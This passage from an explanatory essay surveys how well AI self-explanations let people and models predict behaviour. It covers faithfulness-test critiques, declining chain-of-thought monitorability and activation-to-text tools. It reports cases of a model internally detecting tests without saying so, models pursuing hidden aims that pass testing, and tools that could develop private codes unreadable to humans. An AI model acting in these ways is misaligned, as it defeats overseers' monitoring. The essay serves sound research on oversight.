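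Reasoning written before the answer helped the predictor far more than an explanation written afterwards. This is consistent with the idea that only the earlier text can influence the answer, but does not prove it. When the predictor used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, accuracy still rose by 18.2 points on average, about three-quarters of the gain for Llama itself. Much of the reasoning was evidently about the passage. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The predictor then changed its prediction of the model's response from a date to no answer, which was correct.

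Rewriting the attributions as smoother prose made them much less helpful than quoting the influential sentence in a fixed template, which is a useful warning to designers.

### People gained confidence but little accuracy

All these predictors were language models, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* also reports a test with 28 people. They saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, predicted its answer to a related question, and then predicted again after reading its explanation. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

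Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. For example, one participant read that many pupils receive free or cheap school lunches through a national programme, and used this to predict the model's answer about who was guaranteed lunch. But a persuasive detail could also mislead people. Another participant had predicted an answer correctly, but then read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, inferred that the model would judge police work dangerous, and switched to the wrong prediction. Similarly, the narratives in Marusich and colleagues' experiment led people to follow the AI more without making their decisions more accurate.

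Language models that did the same task gained far more than people did, about 15 percentage points for a strong predictor and 30 for a weak one. Some of this may reflect more frequent guessing, because the programs first had to judge whether they had enough information to predict an answer. When a program and a person answered the same question, their predictions agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Gains for programs are therefore weak evidence of gains for people. The human study was small and used an old model, so a larger study with late-2026 models might find more benefit.

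*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026) describes another weakness of automated tests. In its experiments, language models predicted how simpler programs would classify texts, for example by a person's profession. The simpler program had misclassified half of the test texts, so a predictor that always chose the correct category would score 50%. Yet some predictors scored above 70% knowing only the task and the category names, without explanations or examples of the program's decisions, because they tended to make the same mistakes as the program. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

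The researchers then replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_0", so that predictors would have to rely on the explanations. The best-scoring explanations only revealed which category, such as "surgeon", each label stood for. They did not describe how the program made decisions.

Mayne and colleagues' design avoids the first of these problems, because a predictor that ignored the explanations would show no gain. It also used real category names, so the predictor had no coded labels to decipher. The design can distinguish explanations that report the model's reasons from those that teach the predictor about the subject only by comparing them with other models' explanations, and that difference was small.

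### Whether predicting the model means knowing its process

The addition case shows that an explanation can help people predict a model's answers even when it doesn't describe the model's process. Someone who believes that Claude 3.5 Haiku carries the 1 will predict 95 for 36 + 59 and 94 for 36 + 58, and will usually be right. Her predictions would fail only where carrying gives a different result from the model's method, which combines an estimate with a last digit. For example, the schoolbook method works equally well for numbers of any length, so she would expect the model to add two 20-digit numbers just as reliably without writing out the steps. An estimate and a last digit would not be enough to do that.

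A test of prediction therefore mainly reveals the criteria for a decision, meaning which facts affect it and in what direction. It reveals much less about how the model gets from those facts to the answer. The criteria may be enough for a rejected borrower or a patient. A developer who worries that a model is pursuing a hidden aim needs to know more, because such a model might behave predictably in every case that anyone thought to test. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures average behaviour when models have no clear incentive to mislead, and that it does not provide the assurance that safety-critical uses require.

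Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that existing tests measure faithfulness in language models at all. Many tests change the input and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Their position paper lists three reasons why this can go wrong:

- The same model can give different answers to the same input, so a changed answer may be due to chance.
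- Removing a comma can change an answer, so two cases that look alike to a person may not be alike for the model.
- A model may keep its answer after researchers remove the words that supposedly decided it, because it can fall back on what it learned in training.

These objections apply more to some tests than others. Mayne and colleagues measured the effect of randomness for two models, and they took their altered cases from real records, which avoided the strange sentences that deleting words can produce. They did not remove sensitivity to wording, though they reached the same conclusions with different prompts. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that their last point can also count as a result rather than a flaw. If the answer stays the same without the words that an explanation cites as its basis, the explanation was probably wrong.

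Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend that researchers also measure *actionability*, or whether an explanation helps people make better decisions and take effective action. In medicine, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. She could judge the arguments on their merits, so how the model produced them would matter less. But the researchers do not offer actionability as a replacement for faithfulness, and write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That is true when the action depends on how the model works, as it does for someone contesting a refusal of credit, but it seems too strict for a doctor who can check each argument against the patient's notes.

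### Translating internal activity into text

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A November OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. If so, developers probably can't keep models from developing it just by adjusting the later stages of training.

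Anthropic has seen the same trend in its own models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which for years aimed to explain neural networks completely, now prioritizes work that can improve safety within 18 months. That work includes tools that turn a model's internal activity directly into text, so that developers do not have to rely on what the model writes.

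In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one such tool. At any point in a text, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers train one copy of the model to describe this list in words and a second copy to rebuild the list from the description alone. Both copies receive a higher reward the closer the rebuilt list is to the original.

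The addition case suggests why this might work better than asking the model. An untrained copy might well describe the internal state as "carry the 1", since it starts with the same habits as the original. But the other copy could hardly rebuild a state that represents "near 92" and "ends in 5" from those words. Training should therefore favour descriptions that mention the estimate and the last digit. (This is an illustration, not one of the paper's results.)

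Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where the model's internal state indicated that it was being tested, although its written output did not. They confirmed such findings with other methods. The tool's descriptions became more informative as training went on. In a separate test, AI agents with the tool were better than those without it at working out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

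The training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which odd word choices carry information that no human reader would notice. This would be the same fault as leakage in concept models. A description could also include a false but fluent detail if that did not make the list harder to rebuild. So developers have to test these texts too, for instance by changing the internal state that a description mentions and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

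Lindsey reports that Anthropic already monitors models in use with systems built on translation tools, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.
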